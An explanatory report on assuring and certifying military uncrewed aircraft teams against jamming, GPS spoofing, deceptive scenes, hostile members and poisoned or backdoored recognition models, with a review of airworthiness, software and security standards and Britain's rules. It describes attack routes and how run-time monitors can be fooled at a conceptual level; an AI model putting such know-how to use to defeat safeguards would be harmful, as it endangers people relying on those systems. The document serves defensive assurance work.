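# Certifying military drone swarms and uncrewed aircraft teams against adversarial manipulation

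## Aircraft teams, the ways to manipulate them, and what assurance means

An uncrewed aircraft team is a group of uncrewed aircraft that share information and divide a task, with or without a crewed aircraft among them. Armed forces want such teams because one operator can direct many aircraft and the group can lose a few members and still finish the job. Sharing information also gives an opponent more to attack. An aircraft that steers by radio messages, satellite signals and reports from nearby aircraft will act on the information it receives, whether true or false. Before a team flies, a defence authority has to judge whether it will behave acceptably while an opponent tries to manipulate it, and somebody has to accept the remaining risk, but no single test or certificate is enough to settle both matters.

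### What a team does that a single drone does not

People use the word "swarm" loosely for all such groups. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, applies it to anything from three drones to thousands that carry out a mission together "with limited need for human attention and control". The 2026 draft glossary of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates British military flying, requires only two uncrewed aircraft, provided that someone controls them "collaboratively rather than individually". Neither definition specifies where the group's behaviour comes from. It is more useful here to define a swarm more strictly, as a team whose group behaviour comes mainly from local interactions between its members and only to a small degree from a central plan. Such behaviour is emergent, meaning that it arises from the interactions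 and no single aircraft's program contains it. Drone light shows of any size are not swarms in this sense, because they run on preplanned motions.

*Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, by Cullen, Karafili and colleagues, describes a scenario that shows how members of a drone team support one another. A commander gives four drones seven flood sites to watch, and a lead drone divides the sites among them. One drone then picks up a distress call from a crashed crewed aircraft, authenticates it, decides on its own to leave and search, and tells the lead drone, which reassigns the seven sites to the remaining three. A fifth drone joins. The searching drone is attacked and makes an emergency landing, so the lead drone sends the two nearest aircraft to take over the search and leaves the other two on surveillance. All of this depends on members reporting their position and condition.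 The paper states that it assumes the lead drone is never lost and every message arrives, but an opponent would attack both the lead drone and the messages.

A team also has more options when an aircraft loses its command connection to its operator, which is called a lost link. A lone drone with a lost link can only run a stored routine, such as circling, landing or flying home. A team member may still be able to communicate with nearby aircraft, and through them receive new tasks or send back its images.

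How many real teams work like this is disputed. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Robert Tollast prefers the label "single operator, multi-platform" for current technology and finds no use of swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. Fink and Westlake, in *NATO Drones* (2026), hold that Ukraine already uses swarm systems, and report that software from the firm Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions there since April 2024. They help build that software, and a mission it supported did not necessarily involve several aircraft coordinating. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a swarm. The system described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) fits Tollast's label well. An operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes for the whole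 group that avoid collisions. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month.

### An example: eight surveillance aircraft

Suppose an army flies eight small, unarmed fixed-wing aircraft to watch a stretch of countryside. Each carries a satellite navigation receiver, a camera, and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The aircraft can use those measurements to work out its own movement without any outside signal, though the error grows with time. The eight broadcast their positions to one another by radio so that they can keep apart and divide the ground between them. One operator assigns the area and receives the pictures. Similar equipment already exists. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo,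 2025) describes a demonstration in which ten quadcopters relayed video to operators on the ground.

In peacetime airspace the hazards are physical. An aircraft can hit a crewed aeroplane or fall on someone, two of the eight can collide and drop wreckage, and one can fly away, out of its operator's control and into airspace where nobody expects it. Under the MAA's *Uncrewed Air Systems Categorization*, Britain's rule for sorting military drones by risk, the danger depends on mass, size, speed, range, how long people are exposed, the airspace, training, and how robust the radio link is.

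Combat adds other hazards to these. The opponent may capture an aircraft and study it, or follow one back to its operator. The team may leave part of the area unwatched without anyone noticing. The worst case for an unarmed team is probably a convincing false report, in which the aircraft report a vehicle in the wrong location and a commander fires there, killing people who were not the target.

### Five routes of manipulation

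Jamming drowns out a wanted signal with interference. When an opponent jams the team's radios, the operator can no longer command the aircraft or receive their pictures, and the eight aircraft no longer receive one another's positions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes an attack that can follow, in which the attacker breaks the pairing between a drone and its controller and then connects his own controller. Jamming is one part of contested communications, a wider condition in which an opponent jams, intercepts, delays or falsifies radio links. Even a short delay matters, because an aircraft flying at 25 metres per second is 50 metres from its reported position after two seconds.

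Jammers also work against satellite navigation, where one transmitter can reach the whole team. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) cites a press report of GPS jamming that brought down 46 drones during a show in Hong Kong and did HK$1 million of damage. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. If each of the eight surveillance aircraft had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing on a flight, all eight would fail together once in ten million billion flights. That calculation doesn't apply when one jammer can reach all of them.

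Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, usually to disrupt navigation. *A Comprehensive Survey* rates GPS spoofing as easy, since the false signal need only be slightly stronger than the true one. That applies to the open civil signals; the encrypted ones reserved for military receivers are much harder to forge. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) explains that the attack falsifies the drone's position and velocity, which sends it along a wrong path. In a team, the error spreads. If a spoofer shifts one aircraft's calculated position 300 metres to the east, the aircraft broadcasts that position and its neighbours leave space for it there instead of at its true location. The positions it reports for objects seen by its camera are also off by 300 metres, because it calculates them from its own. Checking the calculated position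 against the inertial sensors or the camera can expose the error, though a slow drift is harder to catch than a jump.

Flying without satellite navigation prevents this kind of spoofing, but it does not by itself make drones invulnerable to electronic warfare. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes such drones as invulnerable, yet by its own account they rely on secure communications to keep their orientation, so they still depend on radio.

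A deceptive scene misleads the cameras and the target-recognition software. It can be a dummy vehicle or a pattern that exploits the software. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warns that changes too small for a person to notice can make a trained algorithm give a wrong answer. The opponent transmits nothing for the team's radios to detect, and every link and navigation signal can be working correctly. Fink and Westlake make the point about armed drones, where a system that navigates perfectly and hits the wrong target has failed. If all eight aircraft run the same recognition software, their matching reports may all repeat the same mistake, so the size of the team gives little protection.

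The fourth route corrupts the information that members share. A hostile member is an aircraft in the team that an opponent controls or impersonates, and that sends false information to the others. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists such insiders among the serious risks to swarms, together with intrusions that spread from drone to drone, and notes that small onboard computers and constantly changing networks make these risks worse. Encryption keeps outsiders away from the messages, but a captured aircraft may hold genuine keys. Under the rules that Cullen and colleagues wrote for their scenario, a drone performs a task when its leader requests it, so anyone who can pass as the leader can command the team. A humane exception lets a drone accept requests from a human ally in an emergency, but it also gives an opponent a reason to fake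 a distress call. In the team of eight aircraft, a hostile member could claim to be watching a valley that it has left. A spoofed aircraft might send the same false position, but an opponent who controls a member can adjust the false reports as the others react.

The last route is to poison data or tamper with components before the aircraft are delivered. Dstl warns that an attacker who changes only a small part of the example images a recognition algorithm learns from can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that alters the algorithm's behaviour in very specific circumstances. Ordinary tests are unlikely to create those circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey* adds firmware (the code inside a device's electronics) and the supply chain as points of attack, and notes that a compromised component may be difficult to detect once the drone is on a mission. Eight aircraft from one production line would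 probably all carry the same compromised component.

### What assurance means

Assurance means producing justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirements, but it is not a guarantee. Dstl advises trying to make the system fail, to find evidence against it as well as for it, and suspects that anyone who finds no evidence against it has not looked hard enough. Its guide also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks the system against its specification, such as whether each of the eight aircraft turns for home within ten seconds of losing its link. Validation checks the system against what users need, including whether turning for home is the right response to a lost link.

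The usual way to organise the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The definition of that environment matters a great deal. Engineers call the conditions in which a system has been designed and shown to work its operational design domain. Dstl places algorithm inputs that come from a deliberate attack inside the operational domain, along with those from broken sensors. On that view, tests of the eight aircraft with clean signals and uncompromised neighbours cover only part of the conditions for which an army buys them.

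Evidence is harder to gather for a team than for a single aircraft. Dstl judges that understanding one autonomous system is already challenging, and that each further system makes the problem exponentially harder. If each aircraft's satellite navigation can be sound, jammed or spoofed, one aircraft has three conditions to test and a team of eight has 6,561 combinations. The eight also have 28 radio links between pairs, and if each link can be up or down, there are more than 268 million patterns. No flight-test programme could cover them all, so developers rely on simulation and then need evidence that it resembles the real world. Responsibility for faults is also harder to assign. When every aircraft works properly alone and a fault appears only when they fly together, it is unclear which one to change, and Dstl acknowledges that there are no good answers yet.

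Run-time assurance is one way to avoid having to prove everything about a complex controller. A simple, trusted monitor watches the controller in operation and overrides it when the system nears a safety limit. Dstl describes a monitor of this type that replaces a failed output with a default value, which may be just good enough for the system to reach a stationary safe state. Unlike a car, a fixed-wing aircraft cannot simply stop, so its monitor needs the aircraft's position and a safe place to send it. If the monitor gets that position from the same spoofed receiver as the controller, it will not detect that the aircraft is nearing a limit.

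### Who approves what

Assurance produces evidence but does not give anyone permission. Developers, buyers and independent assessors all contribute evidence, which different people then use to answer different questions.

| Process | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness certification | Can the aircraft fly without unacceptable danger to people in the air or on the ground? | A military airworthiness authority, such as the MAA in Britain |
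| Cybersecurity authorisation | Is the risk from attacks on its computers, software and networks low enough to let it operate? | A senior official who accepts that risk, known in the US armed forces as an authorizing official |
| Operational testing | Can ordinary troops do the job with it in realistic conditions? | Military testers, ideally independent of the developer, report; commanders or ministers decide whether to field it |
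| Legal weapons review | Would international law forbid its use in some or all circumstances? | The state, on the advice of its lawyers |

Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets stated requirements. Airworthiness is an aircraft's fitness to fly without unacceptable danger to people in the air or on the ground. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) issues a military type certificate once a new design has completed its certification process. For uncrewed aircraft, the responsible organisation first proposes a risk category and the MAA endorses it. Many small drones never need a type certificate. Under British rules, the person accountable for the flying is still responsible for accepting the remaining risk and must be satisfied that the benefit outweighs it.

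The first two rows of the table overlap because the MAA's draft glossary includes cyber security for airworthiness in its definition of air safety. Legal review rests on Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that have joined the protocol to examine new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Eight unarmed surveillance aircraft might fall outside such a review, but that would be hard to argue if the army linked their target reports directly to a gun.

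A single feature can lead a system to pass one of these examinations and fail another. Suppose that each of the eight aircraft, on losing its command link, climbs to a set height, flies home by satellite navigation along a route that avoids towns, and lands. An airworthiness authority has reason to like this behaviour because it is predictable, air traffic controllers can plan for it, and it keeps the aircraft away from people. In an operational test, the opposing side switches on a jammer. All eight aircraft lose their links and fly home, leaving the area unwatched for as long as the jammer runs. The team has failed at its job, but the airworthiness decision was still correct, because air safety as the MAA defines it "does not address survivability in a hostile environment". A cybersecurity authorisation might also stand, since nobody broke into a computer.

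The obvious fix is to let the aircraft continue without the link, dividing the ground among themselves. That could satisfy the operational testers, at least while the aircraft can still communicate with one another. But the designers would then have to return to the airworthiness authority, which would have to consider eight aircraft that stay in the air when no operator can call them down.

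## Existing airworthiness, software and security standards

An authority assessing eight aircraft that stay in the air without a command link would start from existing standards. Military regulators seldom write airworthiness rules from scratch. They adopt a code of design requirements, usually one derived from civil rules, and add engineering standards for developing systems, writing software and protecting aircraft against electronic attack. British rules draw on related codes and standards. The drafters of these documents mostly had in mind a single aircraft with a crew on board or at least an operator in control.

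### NATO's code and Australia's additions

STANAG 4671, a NATO standardisation agreement, is the alliance's airworthiness code for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft. It is based on CS-23, the European civil code for small aeroplanes. A developer who follows it must run a system safety programme to work out how the aircraft can fail and how severe and likely each failure would be. This work continues until the certifying authority accepts the remaining risk. Software must meet an assurance level that rises with the harm a fault could cause.

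Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) accepts the code, but only with supplements, for its Certified category, which covers aircraft that may fly over populous areas. DASA's *Certified Category UAS* lists what the code leaves out, including cyber security, equipment for sensing and avoiding other aircraft, weapons release, and the aircraft's specific military role and environment. The code also does not cover protecting the command link from "wilful interference". Around 2021, DASA noted that designers and authorities had so far made little use of the code, so it lacked a proven safety record.

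The Australian supplements are firmer on some points than on others. For cyber security, DASA applies the design requirements it already uses for crewed aircraft, but it sees an additional risk in uncrewed ones because the operator is not on board and so much of the aircraft's control passes over the link. DASA prescribes no design requirement for deliberate interference with that link, and expects the organisations that design or buy the aircraft to deal with it "robustly". Its advice on armed aircraft is more detailed: designers should consider having weapons go to a predetermined safe state when the link drops, adding interlocks in case commands arrive corrupted, and checking whether low-integrity GPS is good enough for targeting when nobody can see the target area. Most of this is advice, and the essential requirement is only that the safety programme account for the lack of a pilot on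 board.

STANAG 4671 covers only some autonomous flight. It allows automated contingency routines, such as flying home when the link is lost, because engineers program them before the mission and the crew can predict the result. It excludes "non-deterministic flight", in which nobody has fixed the flight profile in advance or the remote pilot and air traffic control cannot predict what the aircraft will do. For designs capable of such flight, Australia requires the applicant to propose suitable design requirements to DASA for approval. These requirements need to cover only behaviour that directly affects airworthiness and could reduce it.

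If each of the eight surveillance aircraft flies home when its link fails, the behaviour fits the code. If they instead divide the ground among themselves again, each aircraft's next move depends on what the others report, which an operator who has lost the link does not know. That behaviour could fall outside the code even if the software contained no randomness, because DASA's test is whether people can predict the flight. The developer would then have to write the requirements as well as meet them. DASA also warns that it could reject STANAG 4671 as a basis altogether if the design or role is novel enough.

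### From aircraft function to line of code

Standards for how engineers work sit below the airworthiness code. ARP4754B, from the engineering body SAE International, covers the development of an aircraft and its systems. Engineers first list what the aircraft must do, such as navigate, keep clear of other aircraft and return home. They then grade each function by how severe the effects of its failure would be. CASA's *Airworthiness cybersecurity of remotely piloted aircraft systems (RPAS)* (2026), guidance from Australia's civil regulator, reproduces the usual grades: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor, and no safety effect. The grade sets a development assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect, and higher levels require more evidence.

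The evidence consists of hazard assessments, written requirements and records that connect each requirement to its source and its tests. Under ARP4754B, developers must validate the requirements by showing that they are "correct and complete". Engineers must therefore be able to write down in advance everything the aircraft should do. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) added advice on applying the standard but no new obligations.

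This process is poorly suited to a team under attack for two reasons. First, it starts from a "failure condition" that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. A satellite receiver that follows a false signal may have no broken part or coding error. An engineer could still record the attack as an external event, or classify the receiver's acceptance of the signal as a design error, but a list of component failures would not prompt them to do so. Second, the process focuses on one aircraft, whereas watching the whole area is a function of the group. Researchers have only begun to apply ARP4754B to a swarm.

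DO-178C applies to functions implemented in software. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, and US and European civil regulators accept it. Its central requirement is traceability from each system requirement to high-level software requirements, then to more detailed ones, and finally to source code. An assessor must be able to trace these links in both directions to confirm that every requirement is implemented and that all the code serves a requirement. Engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

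Suppose the eight aircraft must turn for home within ten seconds of losing the command link. The code will contain a timer and a branch that depends on it. An assessor can point to those lines, run one test in which the link drops and another in which it holds, and confirm that the software took both branches. Any code that no test reaches needs an explanation, which may be a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

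Engineers usually meet a requirement that camera software recognise a lorry by training a neural network on labelled images. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the answers are mostly right. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe how this undermines traceability and test coverage. People cannot interpret the weights, so no assessor can identify the ones that implement "lorry" and trace them to a requirement. Much of the requirement was never written down, because the training images define it. Coverage measurements also lose their meaning. Every image passes through the whole network, so a single test case can produce 100 per cent coverage while giving the assessor almost no information about how the network will handle the next image.

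Flaherty explains in *Getting to trust AI* that once training ends and engineers freeze the weights, a network gives the same output for the same input. The difficulty is predicting how it will respond to inputs that nobody has tried, rather than randomness. Hardware is also a problem, because networks often run on graphics processors, whose makers release a new design about every 18 months and keep much of the technical detail secret. One such processor contains 650 kilobytes of proprietary microcode that controls power management and other functions. Flaherty reports that the current advice is to use programmable chips whose workings developers can document.

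### Standards for learned software

SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 plan to address this gap with a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It would add a separate development process for machine learning between ARP4754B and DO-178C. Developers would write requirements for the learned component, control the quality of the data, train and verify the model, and then show that it still performs as it did in training after they move it to the aircraft's computer. The last step matters because developers usually train models on much more powerful machines with different software.

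According to the committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than assurance level C, so developers could not use it for a function assigned level A or B. It also excludes information security. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, is left to a second issue, although researchers commonly use it to train aircraft to cooperate. The vehicle recogniser used by a team of eight aircraft could perhaps meet the first issue, but a learned controller that divides the ground among the aircraft would probably have to wait for the second.

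The joint standard is also behind schedule. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026 and still describes the standard as a draft, so defence authorities do not yet have a finished version to cite. A separate report on information security has the same target date, and one on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

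The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in publishing interim guidance. The second issue of its concept paper, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates to March 2024, is based on "learning assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the resulting model performs well enough on new data. Developers have to document where the data came from, test on independent datasets, check how small disturbances affect the output, and record the route from raw data to the delivered model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only supervised models trained before deployment, and none at levels A or B. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

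One of EASA's objectives requires applicants to give quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may perform with new data, but these limits may not hold against an opponent. Suppose a recogniser makes no mistakes on 3,000 independently chosen test images. That result gives about 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below one in a thousand, provided that the images in service come from the same mixture as the test images. An opponent breaks that condition on purpose. An opponent who finds a paint pattern that fools the recogniser can put it on every vehicle. The error rate for those vehicles may then be close to 100 per cent, even though the original figure was correct for the mixture tested.

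EASA is turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. By September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving in that direction. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for military use, so these rules will apply to combat aircraft only where defence authorities choose to adopt them.

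The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Its first trial with Collins Aerospace concerned a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them, and the FAA and Collins agreed what evidence would be enough for that level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the draft ARP6983/ED-324 concentrates on the development process and gives too little weight to the resulting model. The FAA wants measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. That emphasis seems better for a military buyer, since an opponent attacks the finished model. Process records still help to detect poisoned training data, which tests of the finished model can easily miss.

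AMLAS, a University of York method published by Hawkins and colleagues in 2021, guides developers through six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of a safety case, the argument for why that evidence is sufficient. The ARP6983/ED-324 committee drew on AMLAS. The method is guidance and has no certificate of its own. Because it takes the system's safety requirements as given and focuses on one learned component, other researchers have had to adapt it for swarms.

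Military efforts to update the rules lagged behind those in civil aviation, according to Capdevila Llompart's (2023) Munich master's thesis, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*. She tried the civil approach on a camera system that guides aerial refuelling and proposed a new NATO standard (STANAG).

### How the security standards define an attack

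DO-326B and DO-356A deal directly with attackers. DO-326B describes the security process that an applicant follows, and DO-356A supplies methods for carrying it out. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) sets out the steps and accepts earlier editions of the process standard as a way of meeting EASA's rules. The applicant describes the aircraft's operating environment, identifies what needs protection, traces the paths an attacker could take, and assesses how each attack would affect safety. If the risk is too high, the applicant adds protection and assesses the risk again. The evidence includes analysis, inspections, robustness tests and, where necessary, tests from an adversary's point of view.

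All of this applies only to attacks that meet the standards' definition of "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (DO-326A, 2014) defines the term as "human-initiated actions with the potential to affect the aircraft" through unauthorised "access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information or system interfaces. The definition ends by excluding jamming, although "denial" and "disruption" could describe it. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (DO-356A, 2018) changes the wording, and later civil documents differ again. *Hacker No Fly Zone*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how a proposed US drone rule uses the term.

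| Document | What it includes | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| DO-326A, RTCA, 2014 | "the effects of malware on infected devices"; "the logical effects of external systems on aircraft systems" | "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" |
| DO-356A, RTCA, 2018 | "the consequences of malware and forged data"; "the effects of external systems on aircraft systems" | "physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance" |
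| Proposed US drone rule, Crowell & Moring | Malware; effects of external systems, such as attacks through the software supply chain | Physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming |
| Australian civil guidance, CASA, 2026 | False GPS signals and the jamming of GPS or command links, both as examples of threats | No exclusion of jamming |

The 2014 definition therefore explicitly excludes jamming, and the 2018 exclusion of "electromagnetic disturbance" most naturally covers it too. Spoofing is less clear, because neither definition mentions it. A false satellite signal fits "forged data" well, and its effect on the aircraft is logical, since the receiver reads the signal perfectly but calculates a wrong position from it. DO-326A also does not address "communication, navigation, and surveillance services managed by national agencies", with GPS as an example. This is better read as excluding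 the security of the satellites and their operators, while the receiver on the aircraft remains the developer's concern. A developer could still argue that it puts GPS spoofing out of scope, so a buyer would be wise to settle the point in the contract.

The newer edition of the process standard does not appear to settle the question. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), the European equivalent of DO-326B, lists its main changes as a better description of the security process, a clearer way to judge the impact of design changes, and a questionnaire for that purpose. It does not list a change to the definition. EASA's guidance takes its terms from a EUROCAE glossary. The catalogue publisher GlobalSpec reproduces a definition credited to that glossary, which also excludes "electromagnetic disturbance".

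The exclusion is defensible for an airliner, because jamming is the responsibility of the authorities that police the radio spectrum, and a crew with other means of navigation can usually cope. DO-326A was aimed at large aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats, not at the small aeroplanes whose rules gave rise to STANAG 4671, although DO-356A allows for wider use. For the eight surveillance aircraft, however, the exclusion leaves out the attack they are most likely to face. Australia's military cyber requirements do not obviously bring that attack back into scope. DASA's *Cyber Security* uses the same civil term for the subject, and DASA leaves wilful interference with the command link to the designer and buyer.

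Authorities can bring jamming back into security assessments by widening the list of attacks, without needing a new theory of security. CASA sorts threats with a checklist from computer security, in which false satellite signals count as spoofing and jamming counts as denial of service. The Italian Ministry of Defence (2020) covers intentional electromagnetic interference alongside the DO-326A process in its military guidance.

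Designers of a team must also decide where one system ends. CASA draws the boundary around the aircraft, its control station, the links between them and any other infrastructure that safe control depends on. It notes that aviation networks have historically trusted messages from inside the boundary and rarely use cryptography there. If designers draw one boundary around all eight aircraft, a captured member is on the trusted side. If each aircraft has its own boundary, every position report from a neighbour comes from outside, and CASA calls for particular attention to such data. Separate boundaries require more work but are safer for a team that may lose members to an opponent.

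### Random failures and deliberate attacks

A more basic objection to the safety standards is that they express acceptable risk as a rate. For airliners, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A rate suits worn bearings and faulty chips, which fail regardless of what the aircraft is doing, but an opponent acts when a failure will do the most harm.

If each of the eight aircraft in the earlier example has a 0.001 probability of losing navigation during a mission, and the failures are independent, the probability that all eight fail is 10⁻²⁴. But an opponent might also cover the area with a false satellite signal that defeats all eight. If the probability of that is c, the probability of losing the whole team becomes c + (1 − c) × 10⁻²⁴, which is practically c. If one mission in a hundred meets such an attack, the team fails about once in a hundred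 missions. Adding a ninth aircraft would make the independent term a thousand times smaller but would not change c.

The safety assessment methods that accompany ARP4754B include a search for common causes of failure, such as a power supply that two computers share. No competent assessor would treat eight receivers that use the same satellites as independent. But the search normally covers only one aircraft, and here the shared cause affects eight. In Australia, the requirement on single-point failures applies to aircraft under STANAG 4671 only when the consequence is catastrophic. One small aircraft losing its way over farmland may not count as catastrophic, and an assessor who considers the eight aircraft separately could reach that conclusion for each of them.

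An attacker's choice of timing is harder to address within the safety standards. Suppose that losing navigation endangers people only while an aircraft passes close to a busy air route, which takes 36 seconds of each flight hour. A random failure with a rate of 0.001 per hour would occur during that period about once in 100,000 flight hours. An opponent who can watch the aircraft would wait for those 36 seconds to attack. The hourly average is then a poor measure of the danger, and a record of quiet peacetime flying does not help to estimate it. RTCA concedes the general point in DO-356A that existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption".

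EASA's version of the security standards assesses risk by combining the severity of an attack's result with the difficulty of carrying it out. Like the other security standards, it does not try to estimate how often attacks occur. An attack rates as difficult if it needs rare skill, special equipment and access to the factory, and as easy if it needs only a cheap transmitter and a public instruction manual. An easy attack with severe consequences is unacceptable even if there is no record of anyone trying it. The opponent's freedom to choose when to attack no longer upsets the calculation, because the assessor can assume the worst moment from the start.

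The reply succeeds in principle but leaves large gaps in practice. The assessment may leave out jamming entirely, for the reason given above. Difficulty also depends on the attacker. An army may routinely issue equipment that a criminal could not get, and a captured aircraft can make a difficult attack easy within weeks. EASA requires design holders to reassess the risk when unforeseen threats appear, but a procedure for reporting occurrences and notifying operators suits airlines better than forces in combat. A difficulty rating is also a judgement that can't be checked by counting events, as a failure rate can. The best test is to pay skilled people to attempt the attack.

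Rating severity is the bigger problem for a team, because these processes count only harm to flight safety. Under CASA's guidance for lower-risk operations, a threat to a function needs detailed assessment if losing the function would be hazardous or catastrophic. For less severe losses, the applicant records the analysis and its assumptions. Spoofing one of the eight aircraft over open country might well fall into the less severe category. Yet the same signal could falsify all eight aircraft's reports of a vehicle's location and lead a commander to fire on the wrong place. Because the aircraft would still land safely, an assessor could rate the attack as easy but its effect on airworthiness as minor, and accept the risk without breaking any rule.

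Some of the protections in CASA's guidance would help against spoofing if designers choose them to guard against a shared cause of failure. Voting among duplicate units is a standard defence against random faults, but three satellite receivers that pick up the same false signal will report the same false position. Comparing signals that arrive by different physical routes is better. A camera that matches the ground to a map does not depend on satellites, so an opponent would need a second kind of attack, although cloud can block the view of all eight cameras at once.

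### The European Defence Agency's proposals

The European Defence Agency's working group on AI trustworthiness has tried to supply some of what the civil standards leave out. Its *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) includes a risk guideline that lists attacks on learned software alongside poor data, badly chosen tests and hardware faults. For each risk, the guideline describes the damage, names the qualities to measure, such as robustness or reliability, and suggests remedies from a set of sixteen.

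The guideline groups attacks by what the opponent does to the model. Evasion attacks use deceptive inputs, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle, and poisoning attacks corrupt the training data or the learning process. In an oracle attack, the opponent queries the model and uses its outputs to work out how it functions or to build a copy. The guideline notes that this may allow an enemy to degrade performance "at a chosen point in time". All eight aircraft carry the same software, so an enemy who captures one can test its recogniser at length, find what fools it, and use that later against the other seven.

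The European Defence Agency recommends that developers counter evasion by stating what kind of attacker they expect, including manipulated examples in the training data, and monitoring the model after it enters service. It recommends countering poisoning by checking the origin of data and removing malicious samples. It also proposes detecting inputs that differ from the training data, so that the system can recognise unfamiliar conditions. The agency acknowledges that each defence works against only some attacks and that some defences reduce the model's ordinary performance. Stating the expected attacker is probably the most useful of these steps for certification, because it gives an assessor something definite to test. ARP6983/ED-324 leaves that work to a later report.

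The guideline covers coordination between systems only briefly. It calls for effective communication, protection of messages against attack and manipulation, and a process that continues safely if some of the systems fail. These aims are sensible, but a member that sends false reports poses a different problem from one that fails. If one of eight aircraft stops transmitting, the other seven can detect this and cover its area, but they have no reason to do so if it keeps falsely reporting that it is watching that area. Elsewhere the guideline lists delayed, repeated or corrupted data under hardware failures and recommends redundant hardware and additional software checks. A second radio on the same frequencies is little use against a jammer. The guideline's three kinds of attack all concern the learned model, so spoofed navigation signals do not fit easily into any of them.

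The working group also considers regulations necessary to define which safety risks are tolerable. Its guideline lists qualities to measure but sets no pass marks, so an authority could use it to question the maker of the eight aircraft but would have to decide which answers were good enough.

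## Britain's rules for swarms and for AI in military aircraft

In Britain, the makers of the eight surveillance aircraft would have to satisfy two sets of rules. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) judges the aircraft's airworthiness, and the wider Ministry of Defence (MOD) has its own policy on AI, which covers everything from flight software to personnel systems. Both apply to swarms, and the AI policy explicitly addresses hostile action. But neither the MAA nor the MOD has set a measurable test that a team must pass while under attack.

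### How a swarm gets its category

Uncrewed aircraft on the UK military register must have a category before they fly. Under Regulatory Article 1600 (RA 1600), now in its tenth issue, the MAA classes them as Open, Specific or Certified, and divides Specific into S1 and S2.

| Category | Take-off weight | Distance from the pilot | Who usually answers for the risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
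| Open | Under 25 kg, with lower limits for flying near people | Within sight | A responsible officer | A safety checklist, including software assurance |
| Specific S1 | Under 25 kg | Up to 2 km | A responsible officer | The same checklist |
| Specific S2 | Any | Any | An aviation duty holder | A safety case, a safety target, and a release to service or permit to fly |
| Certified | Any | Any | An aviation duty holder | As for S2, plus a military type certificate |

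Suppose each of the eight aircraft weighs 10 kilograms. They can fly in S1 if they stay within two kilometres of the pilot, avoid densely populated areas and use segregated airspace, which the authorities reserve for particular users. An officer of at least lieutenant colonel's rank, or the equivalent, is responsible for the operation. If the army wants to watch a valley 15 kilometres away, the same aircraft with the same software move to S2. The army then needs a full safety case, and an aviation duty holder, a commander personally responsible for risk to life, takes over responsibility for the operation.

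The Certified category is for systems that the MAA considers too dangerous to fly without certification, given their weight, size, range, airspace and the people below them. Commodore Neil Mathieson, the MAA's head of regulation and certification, says that only one of about 180 uncrewed systems in the British inventory is certified (Allison, 2026, *We have always found a route to yes, says air regulator*).

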